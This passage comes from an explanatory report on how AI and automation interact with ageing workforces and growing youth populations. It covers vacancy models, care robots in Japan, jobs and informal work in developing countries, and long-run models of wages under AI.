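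Marois and colleagues then tested several remedies. Automation that gradually lowers the demand for workers by 15% has by far the largest effect, cutting the vacancy rate from 15% to 4%. Raising participation among people over 50 to Swedish levels cuts it only to 12%. Increasing immigration by 50% barely changes it, partly because immigrants' spending also creates demand for workers.

Automation also substantially increases the share of workers who are unemployed or overqualified. With 15% fewer jobs, Europe would have about 168 million jobs for 173 million workers. If 4% of those jobs stayed vacant, about 11 million people would be unemployed, compared with 5 million without the extra automation.

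The model probably understates how hard it would be to match these people with the vacancies. It has only three skill levels, and the middle one includes clerks, care assistants, electricians and machine operators, so a clerk who loses a job counts as having the right skill level for an electrician's job. The scenario also assumes that employers can automate manual work as well as office work. If they automated mostly office jobs, more clerks would be out of work and more jobs in care and construction would stay unfilled.

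The model also leaves out wages, and employers who can't find enough workers change their plans, as American farmers did after 1964. The 30 million vacancies are better read as a sign of how much pay and services would have to change than as a forecast of unfilled jobs.

### Could higher output make up for fewer workers?

AI could also help an ageing country by raising what each remaining worker produces. *Harnessing the Synergy of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Human Capital Restructuring* (Lee and McKibbin, 2026) collects estimates of this gain. Acemoglu estimates that AI could add 0.1 percentage points a year to American growth. Baily and colleagues expect it to add about one point a year to American productivity growth, and Goldman Sachs expects 1.5 points worldwide over a decade.

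The OECD projects a slowdown of 0.4 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's estimate would offset a quarter of that, while Baily's is more than twice the size of the slowdown. Whether machines can make up for the missing workers therefore depends almost entirely on which estimate is right.

The slowdown will be larger in the parts of Asia that are ageing fastest. The table uses the population projections that Lee and McKibbin report, and assumes that everybody under 65 produces the same amount and that people 65 or older produce nothing. The last column shows how much faster productivity would have to grow each year to make up for ageing.

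| Country | Aged 65 and over, 2023 | Aged 65 and over, 2050 | Extra productivity growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 18.3% | 39.7% | 1.1 points |
| China | 14.3% | 30.9% | 0.8 points |
| Thailand | 14.7% | 29.6% | 0.7 points |
| Japan | 29.6% | 37.5% | 0.4 points |
| United States | 17.4% | 23.1% | 0.3 points |

These figures probably overstate the need in Asia, because many people over 65 work, as in Japan, and children will make up a smaller share of the population. Even so, Acemoglu's estimate would cover about a tenth of South Korea's loss, while Baily's would cover most of it.

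Asian countries may gain less from AI than the United States. Lee and McKibbin point out that farm labourers, construction workers and cleaners have little exposure to AI, and that poorer Asian countries employ more people in such jobs. South Korea, Japan and Singapore score well on an International Monetary Fund (IMF) index of readiness to use AI. Sri Lanka scores below the average for emerging economies, although its share of people aged 65 and over will rise from 12% to 20% by 2050. The IMF said in October 2026 that AI could help offset Asia's shrinking workforce if countries across the region adopted it evenly, according to AsiaOne's *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem* (2026).

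Lee and McKibbin conclude that ageing need not lower living standards if countries invest in skills and spread AI widely. One obstacle is that older people use AI less. In 2024 research they cite, 34% of American workers under 40 used generative AI at work, compared with 17% of those aged 50 and over.

Estimates of growth add up all output in money, so a gain in banking can make up for a loss in nursing. Gains in other industries do help with care, because a richer country can pay its carers more or recruit them from abroad. But if software lets each accountant do twice as much work while each carer still looks after the same number of people, care homes have to raise pay to stop staff leaving for better-paid jobs, and care becomes more expensive relative to other goods and services. The economist William Baumol described this problem in 1967.

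### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has tried to ease its shortage of carers with robots. By the 2018 financial year, 36 of its 47 prefectures subsidised them, typically paying half the cost, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot, according to VoxEU's *Robots and labour in the service sector*. The robots include transfer aids, some worn by carers, for helping people in and out of bed, and mobility robots that help residents move around.

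Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) found that robots made it easier for nursing homes to keep staff. Homes that adopted them also employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. The group's earlier work used 2017 data on about 860 homes. Homes that buy robots may be better run, and so keep more of their staff even without robots. Comparing prefectures with and without robot subsidies can help separate the effect of robots from that of good management, because a prefecture's budget has little to do with how well any one home treats its staff.

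*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) found that robots also led staff to put more of their effort into "human touch" tasks. Homes with robots used restraints less, and fewer of their residents had pressure ulcers. But in a brief on the same research, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston report that mobility robots were associated with more falls, and suggest that frail residents can have problems when they use new machines to become more mobile.

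These robots ease the shortage mainly by keeping carers in their jobs. Suppose a home has 100 carers and loses 15 a year. If robots reduce that to 12, the home needs three fewer recruits a year. The country gains carers only if the three who stay would otherwise have left care altogether. If they would have moved to another nursing home, or if the extra flexible staff came from homes without robots, the country has no more carers than before. Similarly, French firms that bought robots grew partly by taking business from their rivals.

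Robots would ease the shortage much more if they let each carer look after more residents. The studies do not show that this has happened, because the care homes that adopted robots employed more people.

### What can newer robots do?

South Korea has 1,012 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, the most in the world, compared with a global average of 162, according to Digital Watch's *AI and robotics could offset impact of aging populations in Asia*. Analysts at Bank of America argue that robots and AI could support growth there as the workforce shrinks. But these robots work in factories, so a high robot density is little evidence that a country can staff its nursing homes.

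AI is making robots more adaptable. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. General-purpose language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, had several of them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks for *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

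Neither test took place in a home or a hospital, where a mistake can do far more harm than dropping a car part. Suppose a nursing home has 50 residents and staff lift each of them eight times a day. A robot that succeeded 96% of the time would fail 16 times a day. A resident who falls may break a hip, so a carer would have to stand beside the robot at every lift, and the robot would save little time.

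Robots could therefore help sooner in the kitchen, laundry and storeroom, where a failure means a broken plate or a delay. If carers do some of that work now, robots could give them more time with residents long before anyone trusts a robot to lift a person. Trials in working nursing homes, unlike simulations, would show how much time this saves.

### Would office workers take the vacancies?

Office workers who lose their jobs could take some of the vacancies that machines cannot fill. How many would have to switch depends on how fast their jobs disappear. If 2.5% of the original workforce retires each year in the country with 1,000 workers, 250 people retire over ten years while 150 join. If no newcomer takes an office job, offices end the decade with 225 people for 200 jobs. The newcomers fill 150 of the 175 openings in care and other work, so only 25 office workers, one in nine of those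 remaining, need to change occupation.

If AI removes the same 100 office jobs in two years, only 50 people retire and 30 join the workforce in that time. Offices then have 285 people for 200 jobs, and other industries have only five openings left after the newcomers take theirs. Eighty people have no job to go to, however willing they are to retrain. Gradual automation can thus happen largely through young people choosing other work, whereas fast automation forces experienced workers to change industries and may leave too few vacancies for them.

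Many of the vacancies are also unattractive. Causa, Soldani and colleagues (2025) found in *Labour shortages and labour market inequalities* that sectors and occupations with larger shortages tend to involve more shift work and greater risks to mental and physical health. The OECD reports that health care and hospitality attract little interest from jobseekers, and that pay often does not make up for the risks. About 40% of transport firms blame long or unsocial hours for their shortages.

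Changes in pay could fill some care vacancies, but carers may not earn more as a result. Suppose an office job pays €2,500 a month and a care job €2,000. If AI lowers office pay to €2,000, a clerk no longer loses money by moving into care, so vacancies may fill even if carers' pay stays the same. Raising carers' pay requires more spending on care. In many rich countries that money comes largely from the government, which also has more pensions to pay as the population ages.

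Older office workers are likely to find the change hardest. *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* (2025) cites evidence that older workers recover less well from setbacks such as job loss, and that automation has tended to hurt them more. They also gain less from retraining, because a nursing qualification can serve a 25-year-old for 40 years but a 55-year-old for only about ten. André and Schief warn that ageing societies may be worse at moving workers between jobs, which would reduce the gains from AI.

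Retraining can make the shortage of carers worse if it only moves people into higher-skilled jobs. Marois and colleagues tested a programme that moved 5% of low- and medium-skilled workers up a level every five years. It filled the high-skilled jobs but left more medium- and low-skilled ones empty, so the overall vacancy rate stayed at about 15%. Clerks would instead need training for jobs at a similar skill level, such as care assistant or electrician. Machines that take over heavy lifting could let more of them do care work, including those in their fifties.

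## What happens where the workforce is still growing?

Countries with fast-growing workforces have automated less than rich countries because their wages are low. But machines elsewhere can still take the factory and office jobs that their young people hoped to get. Most of these young people will find some kind of work, since few can afford not to work, but it may not pay enough to live on.

### How many jobs do young people need?

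About 1.2 billion people in developing countries will reach working age between 2025 and 2035, according to the World Bank report *The Global Jobs Challenge* (Chrimes, Kose and colleagues, 2026). This is the number of people in those countries who will be aged 15 to 24 in 2035. It comes from the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* and is fairly certain, because all of these people have already been born.

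In the World Bank's *How to create jobs for the world's 1.2 billion new workers*, the bank's president, Ajay Banga, compares the 1.2 billion new workers with the roughly 400 million jobs he expects their countries to create over the next 10 to 15 years. He told Reuters that this leaves a deficit of 800 million jobs, according to Arab News' *World Bank chief sounds alarm about looming jobs crisis* (2026).

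That deficit is misleading. Chrimes and colleagues also give a figure of just over 400 million, but they mean how many of the 1.2 billion would have a job in 2035 if recent trends continued. About 300 million would be neither working nor studying. The other 500 million or so would still be in education or training, as the Center for Global Development's *A Surplus of Workers, a Shortage of Jobs* points out. A 16-year-old at school doesn't need a job yet, so the main concern is the 300 million, a quarter of the total. In 2025, 20% of young people worldwide, or 257 million, were neither working nor studying, according to the Global Donor Platform for Rural Development's *Global Employment Trends for Youth 2026* (2026), which summarises a report by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency.

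Young people can also take over jobs from those who retire. Chrimes and colleagues therefore count the need for jobs between 2025 and 2035 in three ways:

| What they count | All developing countries | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Young people reaching working age | 1.2 billion | 332 million |
| Net growth in the population aged 15 to 64 | 447 million | 234 million |
| Jobs needed to keep the employed share of that population steady | 269 million | 168 million |

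The bottom row applies the employment identity with the participation and unemployment rates held at their 2010–19 levels. It is the best guide to how many jobs these countries need to avoid falling behind, although it assumes that the current share of people in work is good enough. The choice of measure matters most in East Asia and the Pacific, where about 280 million young people will reach working age by 2035 but the population aged 15 to 64 will shrink by 25 million.

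After 2035, most of the growth is in Africa. The population aged 15 to 64 in sub-Saharan Africa should grow by 625 million between 2025 and 2050, an 84% rise, or about 2.5% a year. The working-age population of East Asia and the Pacific grew by a similar 75% between 1977 and 2002, a period in which the region became far richer. Africa starts from a weaker position, with government debt at 56% of annual output in the median African country, compared with 19% in the median East Asian country in 1977.

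### Why people have work but stay poor

Chrimes and colleagues expect almost every country in sub-Saharan Africa to add more working-age people each year than it added jobs each year in the 2010s. This comparison makes the problem look worse than it is, because not everybody of working age wants a job. The number of jobs also rises with the population, since new residents are customers too. The ILO expects employment to grow by 3.1% in low-income countries in 2026, compared with 0.5% in upper-middle-income countries, according to UN News (2026).

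However, the ILO counts people as employed if they sell fruit at the roadside or grow crops to sell from a family plot. Its director-general, Gilbert Houngbo, reports in *Strengthening the Foundations* (2026) that 2.1 billion people, nearly 58% of the world's workers, are in informal employment, usually without legal protection or social insurance. About 284 million workers live in extreme poverty.

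People without savings or unemployment benefit cannot spend months looking for a good job. Suppose 100 street sellers in a town take a total of $500 a day, or $5 each. Ten office workers lose their jobs and start selling too, but customers spend only $20 a day more. The 110 sellers now take $4.73 each. Average earnings have fallen, but unemployment has not risen.

This helps explain why employment in poor countries responds so little to the economy. Chrimes and colleagues find that one extra percentage point of economic growth raises employment growth by 0.2 points in developing countries and 0.4 points in rich ones, though estimates for particular regions vary widely and those for South Asia range from 0.2 to almost 1. When a poor country's economy speeds up or slows down, workers tend to move between formal and informal work rather than in and out of unemployment. Houngbo likewise expects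 economic shocks to lower real wages and increase informal work before they cause open unemployment. A poor country's unemployment rate is therefore a bad measure of how many people machines have displaced, and earnings and the share of workers in formal jobs are better ones.

Slow economic growth keeps pay low even if everybody works. Suppose an African country's workforce grows by 2.5% a year and its output by 4%, the rate that Chrimes and colleagues expect for developing countries as a whole in the 2020s. Output per worker then grows by about 1.5% a year and doubles in about 48 years. If output grew by 6% a year, the average for developing countries in the 2000s, output per worker would double in about 21 years.

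### Low wages keep many machines out

A firm automates a task only if the machine costs less than the workers, so a robot that saves money in Germany may lose money in Ethiopia, where wages are lower. Rapid population growth also spreads each generation's savings over more workers, which leaves less money per worker for machines.

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, try to measure how much local conditions affect automation. For each of 124 economies, they had a language model judge whether existing technology could take over a meaningful part of each of 18,797 work tasks under local conditions. The share of tasks judged automatable ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43% of tasks were judged automatable under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 7% in high-income countries.

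Most earlier studies gave an occupation the same score in every country. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, reports estimates from 2023 and 2024 that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries are highly exposed to AI. These estimates count jobs, while Garg and colleagues count tasks from an American list, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the *Atlas* suggests that scores based on rich countries greatly overstate how much work poor countries could automate today.

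The *Atlas* relies on a language model's judgement, which could be wrong in similar ways for many countries. But its local scores predicted the sophistication of firms' technology better than fixed scores did in 11 of 12 countries, each of which the researchers had left out when fitting their predictions.

Automation in poor countries would also rely more on software that follows fixed rules and less on AI. Such software accounts for more than half of the automatable tasks in low-income countries and about a quarter in high-income ones. AI plays a substantial part in about 35% of automatable tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest. Rich countries automated much of their clerical work decades ago, but poor countries still have a lot of routine work left to automate.

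Low wages protect workers less from software than from robots. Suppose an accounts clerk earns $200 a month, and an AI service costing $20 a month can do a third of the work. The service replaces about $67 of labour a month, so it pays for itself, while a packing machine that costs $40,000 a year does not. Garg and colleagues find that clerical work is exposed to automation even in low-income countries. The obstacle there is often missing digital records or poor internet access, and both can improve much faster than wages rise. Only a quarter of people in low-income countries were online in 2022.

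### Factory jobs that go elsewhere

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan grew rich by moving people from farms into factories. *Premature Deindustrialization* (Rodrik, 2015) finds that this route now ends sooner. In data from 42 countries between about 1950 and 2012, the share of workers in manufacturing rises as a country gets richer, peaks at nearly 20% when income per person reaches about $5,500 in 1990 prices, and then falls. After 2000, the average country's share was 11.7 percentage points lower than it would have been in the 1950s at the same income and population.

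Countries have therefore started to lose factory jobs while they are still poor. According to BRICS Magazine's *Postindustrial False Start*, the United States, Britain, Germany and Sweden began to deindustrialise at incomes of $9,000 to $11,000 per person, Brazil at $5,000 and India at $2,000.

Automation can cause this even in countries without robots. When factories in a rich country become more productive, their goods get cheaper, but people do not buy enough extra goods to keep all the workers busy. A small, poor country sells at the world price. If its factories become more productive, they can sell more abroad and may hire more people. If factories elsewhere become more productive, its factories receive less for what they make. Suppose a workshop sells a shirt for $10 and spends $6 on cloth and power, leaving $4 for wages and profit. If machines abroad push the price down to $9, only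 $3 is left, a fall of 25%.

Rodrik concludes that trade did more than technology to shrink manufacturing in developing countries. Many of them had built up factories behind import barriers, and those factories lost business when the barriers came down. Falling world prices, which partly reflect automation in rich countries, made this worse. Most of Asia avoided the decline, and after adjusting for income and population, Rodrik finds that it is the only region where manufacturing's share of employment did not fall, apart from Mauritius, a small African exporter that he treats separately. Countries that export manufactured goods successfully could therefore still follow the old route, at least until 2012.

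South Korea is an example of how that route can benefit workers. Between 1986 and 1997, employment there grew by 3.0% a year and output by 9.1%. Output per worker therefore rose by about 6% a year, which allowed wages to rise quickly while employers hired millions of people.

Automation could also end this kind of growth by bringing production back to rich countries, which economists call reshoring. Suppose sewing a jacket in Bangladesh costs $3 in wages and shipping it to Europe costs $1. If a machine in Europe can do the sewing for $5, the work stays in Bangladesh. If the machine's cost drops to $3.50, the European firm brings the work home. Factories in Bangladesh still have no reason to automate for local customers, because sewing by hand is cheaper there than using the machine, but they lose the export order.

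Cheaper production can also help exporters in poor countries, because a European firm that sells more jackets needs more cloth, buttons and zips. The effect on these exporters depends on whether they supply the automated firms or compete with them. French firms that bought robots expanded partly by taking business from their French rivals, and foreign competitors could lose orders in the same way.

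A factory may move back to Europe or America for reasons other than automation. Chrimes and colleagues report that world trade now grows at almost half the rate of the 2000s, and that governments introduced more than three times as many trade-restricting measures in the past three years as in the three years before the pandemic. Tariffs can make it worth producing at home even without better machines. They also make it harder for new exporters to follow South Korea's path, whether or not robots add to the difficulty.

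### Could AI make rich countries pull further ahead?

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, models a rich and a poor country that differ only in how productive they are. Both use workers, ordinary capital and "robots", which stand for a wide range of new technologies (World Economic Forum, *Could artificial intelligence widen the gap between rich and poor nations?*, 2020) and can easily replace workers. The rich country has higher wages, so it already has more robots when robots start to improve.

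Suppose robots produce 20% of the rich country's output and 2% of the poor country's. If every robot becomes 10% more productive, output immediately rises by about 2% in the rich country and 0.2% in the poor one. Better robots also make buildings and other equipment more profitable to own in the rich country. If money can cross borders, investors move some from the poor country to the rich one, and the poor country's output then falls for a time.

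The loss can become permanent if robots replace only unskilled workers. The poor country has many unskilled workers, so it exports goods that need a lot of their labour. Robots abroad make those goods cheaper, so each shipment buys fewer imports. A country that mostly exports copper or coffee is probably safer, because robots in Europe cannot produce either.

In the model by Alonso and colleagues, the rich country pulls ahead even if money stays at home, because it has more robots from the start. Only the temporary fall in the poor country's output depends on investors moving money out. Investors already put very little into the poorest countries, where investment per worker in 2024 was just under 3% of the level in rich countries, according to Chrimes and colleagues. These countries have little foreign money to lose, but a small outflow would matter more. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in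 *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, find a similar pattern in a model of Asian economies. Well-prepared economies adopt AI early and grow faster, while poorer ones adopt it later and first face higher borrowing costs. Che and colleagues expect the gap to be temporary, though it could last a long time.

The two models show that a poor country can lose from a technology it has barely begun to use, although neither is a forecast. Counting the automatable jobs in that country would not capture this loss.

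### Call centres and back offices

Outsourced services gave India and the Philippines another way to sell labour abroad. A firm in Chicago can send calls and invoices to Manila without paying for shipping, so low wages are a large advantage. AI threatens this advantage because it costs about the same everywhere. If an American agent costs $5 per customer question and a Filipino agent costs $1, a client has little reason to use either when a chatbot can give good enough answers for 50 cents.

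The best-known evidence so far is more encouraging. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who received an AI assistant that suggested replies. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and by more among less experienced and less skilled agents, according to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026). With a 15% gain, a centre would need about 13% fewer agents, unless cheaper support led clients to send it more questions.

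The trial took place before ChatGPT was released, when the software could only advise an agent. Current systems can often handle a whole conversation, so the study is weak evidence about how many agents clients will want in 2026. It is better evidence that AI can help beginners catch up with experienced workers, as long as employers still hire beginners.

Outsourcing had not solved India's jobs problem even before these systems arrived. The Center for Global Development notes that India's economy has grown rapidly while the share of its people with jobs has declined. If AI now takes over some of the call-centre work, many graduates who would have done it will probably have to accept lower-paid or informal work, where they will compete with less educated people.

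### When cheaper AI pushes people into informal work

Montes-Rojas and colleagues model this kind of shift for a typical Latin American economy in which about half of workers are informal. Formal firms use ordinary capital, workers and imported AI. Informal businesses use only labour, and each extra person adds less output than the one before, as with the street sellers. People move between the two sectors until both pay the same.

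In the model, the effect of cheaper AI depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal workers, which is the percentage by which firms increase AI per worker when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.5, firms use slightly more AI with each worker but spend less on it, which leaves money for hiring. If it is 2, they use AI in place of workers and spend more on it.

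Montes-Rojas and colleagues simulate a 1% fall in the world price of AI. In countries where AI replaces formal workers, firms want fewer of them, and more people end up in informal work. In countries where AI complements formal workers, formal employment, wages and investment all rise, and people can move out of informal work.

It is uncertain which case applies to Latin America. Research by the ILO and the World Bank in 2024, cited by Montes-Rojas and colleagues, estimated that generative AI could affect 26% to 38% of jobs in the region, but only 2% to 5% were at risk of automation, while 8% to 14% could become more productive. These estimates favour the optimistic case, but they date from before AI could carry out long tasks on its own, and the *Atlas* finds that in low- and middle-income countries AI is more likely to replace labour than to assist it.

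The model probably understates what displaced workers lose, because it gives formal and informal workers the same wage. In practice, someone who moves from a bank to a market stall also loses sick pay and a pension. Informal workers are less exposed to AI, which protects their jobs but also limits what they gain from it.

### Leapfrogging and migration

AI could help poor countries by giving people access to scarce expertise. Chrimes and colleagues describe "small AI", which runs on phones with poor internet connections and can help farmers identify crop diseases or decide when to apply fertiliser. A country could offer this advice without first training thousands of agricultural experts, just as many countries adopted mobile phones without building a full network of landlines. Young people in these countries are also better educated than earlier generations, and countries with younger populations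 tend to adapt better to new technology.

Agriculture accounts for almost half of all employment in sub-Saharan Africa, according to a note that Chrimes, Kose and Stamm (2026) published before the full report, so better harvests could raise many incomes. But if every farmer in a district grows 10% more maize and has nowhere else to sell it, the price may fall by more than 10%, leaving farmers poorer and food buyers better off. Roads and export markets can prevent this. Even then, the technology raises what farmers earn rather than the number of people farms can employ.

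AI has hardly reached the poorest countries so far, and low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of ChatGPT use in mid-2025. In the IMF working paper *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a country's gains depend on how much of its work AI can affect, how well prepared it is, and whether it can get the necessary data and technology. Low-income countries are behind on all three. Phones and cheaper models may narrow the gap in access faster than people expect, but they cannot supply the electricity, machinery and customers that a business needs to hire more people.

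Migration would match workers with vacancies more directly. According to the World Bank's *What four charts reveal about the global jobs challenge*, the working-age population of East Asia and the Pacific will shrink by more than 200 million by 2050, while Africa's will grow by 625 million. Ageing countries also need carers and builders, and machines still do this work badly. A care assistant can earn many times more in Germany than in Ghana.

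Even if African migrants replaced all 200 million people that East Asia will lose and filled all 30 million vacancies that Marois and colleagues project for the European Union in 2060, about 395 million of Africa's additional adults would still have to make a living in Africa. Ageing countries are unlikely to admit close to 230 million people, and machines will replace some of the missing workers in China. American policy also shows how quickly a government can restrict migration. In 2025, only two years after a surge, more unauthorised immigrants left the United States than arrived. Migration can transform the lives of those who go, but most young Africans will depend on the jobs and customers they find at home.

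## What happens to labour demand in the long run?

If new tasks for people appear as fast as machines take over old ones, employment can keep growing with population indefinitely. If machines eventually do nearly every task, employers will pay a person no more than a machine costs for the same work, and the number of jobs will depend on how many people accept that pay. Most economic models of these two cases assume that everybody who wants work finds it at the going wage, so they are better guides to pay than to the number of jobs.

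### New tasks that keep pace with machines

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) describes how automation and the creation of new tasks could stay in balance. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, of which people do 60 and machines do 40. Each year machines take over two tasks from people, and inventors replace two of the oldest tasks, both done by machines, with new ones that people do better. People still do 60 tasks, so the labour share stays the same and wages rise with output. The share of people who want to work depends on the ratio of wages to income from capital, which also stays the same, so employment grows at the same rate as the population.

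Automation and the creation of new tasks for people tend to come back into balance. If automation gets ahead, wages fall behind productivity. A new machine then saves less money and a new task costs less to carry out, so inventors looking for profit move from automation to new tasks. This works only if capital does not become too cheap relative to wages. Otherwise, firms automate every task.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) warn in a research brief on the model that this force may not be strong enough. The long fall in the American labour share is some reason to doubt that it is, although a slow correction could still be under way.

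Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, raise a deeper objection. They accept that technology creates new kinds of job, but argue that each is a new combination of the same basic mental operations. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI, consists of deciding on a result, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging it. Once machines can do all of these operations, they can also do any new job made up of them, so new jobs protect workers only while people remain better at some of the operations.

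### Fewer young people and fewer new products

A fall in births could also upset the balance. Basso and Jimeno (2021), in *From secular stagnation to robocalypse*, model an economy in which researchers can invent new products or find ways for robots to make existing ones. Both compete for the same savings and researchers. People have to make every new product at first, but robots can take over later.

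When fewer young people start work, higher wages again encourage automation, and research shifts away from new products. Robots are more productive than workers, so growth speeds up at first. But lasting growth in this model comes from new products, and eventually few products are left to automate. Growth in output per head then slows, and the labour share falls. Longer lives can also encourage automation, because people save more for retirement, which lowers interest rates.

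With the values in Basso and Jimeno's 2020 working paper, output grows about 6.7 times as fast as the workforce in the long run. Output per head grows by about 1.7% a year if the workforce grows by 0.3% a year, and by about 0.85% if the workforce grows by 0.15%. If the workforce stops growing, technology stops growing too.

This result depends on the assumption that robots become harder to make as the economy becomes more complex. Basso and Jimeno need this assumption because otherwise robots would become so cheap that they would take over all production. They set the strength of this effect to match past growth in output and population, not from evidence about how robots are made.

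When the model uses population projections for the United States and for Germany, France, Italy and Spain, ageing lowers the labour share by about 0.6% between 2000 and 2020. The global labour share fell by roughly 4% between 2000 and 2015, so ageing would account for only a small part of the fall.

Policy makes a larger difference. If Americans retire eight years later, which is about two thirds of the expected rise in life expectancy between 1993 and 2055, ageing no longer increases automation. Without later retirement or a move of young workers into research, income per head in 2040 would be about 15% lower. Neither change affects the long-run growth rate.

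The "robocalypse" of the title happens if robots also become much cheaper to produce. Automation then absorbs so much investment that growth slows while the labour share falls sharply. However, if machines could make new products from the start, output per head could grow faster as the population aged, although the labour share would still fall. Better AI makes this early automation more likely, because a system that can follow instructions does not need people to work out the routine first.

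### AI as a helper or a replacement

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, treats AI as a separate kind of capital, which can help workers or replace them. Output is:

Y = K^α × [H^ρ + (φa)^ρ]^((1 − α)/ρ)

K is ordinary physical capital and α is its share of income. H is hours of work, a is AI capital and φ is its productivity. The number ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour. When AI capital grows by 1% and nothing else changes, the wage changes by:

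(1 − α)s − ρs per cent

Here s is AI's share of the combined income of workers and AI. The term (1 − α)s is the productivity effect and ρs is the displacement effect. The wage falls only if ρ is greater than 1 − α, that is, if the elasticity is above 1/α. Yango sets α at 0.33, so the threshold is 3.03. The labour share falls at any elasticity above 1, so when the elasticity is between 1 and 3.03, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of income.

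At the elasticity of 2 that Yango uses, 10% more AI capital raises output by 1.4% and the wage by 0.35%, and lowers the labour share by 1%. The value of 2 is an assumption, because direct estimates for AI are scarce. Most of the estimates that Yango cites lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and the highest is about 1.3, but these measure how easily ordinary capital replaces workers. They are a poor guide to how easily AI does, because AI can do tasks that ordinary machines cannot, such as answering a customer's email.

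The threshold also depends on the assumption that the elasticity between physical capital and the combination of workers and AI is 1. If that elasticity is 0.5, which is within the range Yango cites, the threshold drops to about 1.5, and more AI would lower wages even at the baseline value of 2. Yango calculates that wages rise at the baseline only if the elasticity with physical capital is above about 0.67.

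Better AI raises the return to capital because firms want more capital, while longer lives lower it because people save more for retirement. In the simulations, interest rates rise by about 0.08% after an improvement in AI and fall by about 0.2% after a rise in longevity. Wages rise in both cases, by about 0.03% and 0.14% respectively. Ageing raises wages here because the extra savings give each worker more capital to work with.

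People in this model also choose how many children to have. Better AI makes households slightly richer, so they have slightly more children and work slightly fewer hours. When people expect to live longer, they have fewer children and work more. These are responses to small, temporary changes, so they are a poor guide to a world in which AI permanently does most work.

### When wages rise and then collapse

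Korinek and Suh study the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task humans can. They divide all work into basic tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the amount of computation a machine needs. In their model, machines can do every task below a complexity limit that rises over time, and one unit of capital does the work of one person in those tasks.

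The tasks are complements, like the engine and wheels of a car, so more of one is of little use without the others. As long as only people can do some tasks, adding machines makes those tasks more valuable. The table uses Korinek and Suh's formulas and starting values, in which machines do 61% of tasks and there are 4.6 units of capital per worker.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage, same capital | Wage, twice the capital |
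|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

If capital stays the same, automation spreads machines over more tasks and crowds people into fewer, so the wage falls. If capital doubles, machines produce so much more that the tasks left to people limit output, and the wage rises even when machines can do 80% of tasks.

At about 82% in the middle column and 90% in the right-hand column, there are too few human tasks left to keep everybody busy. Some people then have to do tasks that machines can also do, where a person earns only as much as a unit of capital. Competition for jobs brings everyone else's pay down to the same level, so wages collapse before machines can do everything.

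Wages keep rising as long as capital grows faster than human tasks disappear. Suppose some tasks are always too complex for machines. With the values that Korinek and Suh use, capital can grow by up to 18% a year in the long run. If machines take over less than 9% of the remaining human tasks each year, the wage grows at about twice that rate. Between 9% and 18%, faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18% the wage collapses.

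The 18% is high because each unit of capital is assumed to produce half a unit of output a year. If it produced a quarter of a unit, capital would grow by only 5.5% a year, and wages would collapse if automation were any faster than that.

| Scenario in Korinek and Suh | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all | Rise by about 2% a year |
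| AGI in 20 years | Every task after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Every task after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The dates of 5 and 20 years come from a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton in May 2023. The scenarios assume such a date and show how wages would then behave, so they are not evidence that the date is right.

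Natural resources could make the outcome worse. If land and minerals receive 10% of income, they limit how much capital is worth building. In that version, wages peak after about 10 years and later fall to the machine level, even though some tasks always need people. Automated research has the opposite effect, because better technology raises the output of both workers and machines. Korinek and Suh did not model the two effects together.

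### Pay tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also assumes that AI can learn to do all work, but asks what happens while computing power is limited. If an AI system needs $40 of computing to do what an architect does in an hour, an architect is worth $40 an hour to a firm, because hiring one frees that computing for something else. When AI can do a job, pay therefore falls or rises to the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker, rather than falling to zero.

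Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with producing food and energy. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it. Other work, such as live performance or hospitality, may stay entirely human, but its pay cannot rise above the cost of doing it by machine, since firms would then automate it.

Workers' share of income then falls towards zero, because computing power grows without limit and the number of people doesn't. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers could one day reach 10^54. The brain estimates are a crude measure of the computing needed to replace a worker, since a machine need not imitate a whole brain to do someone's job.

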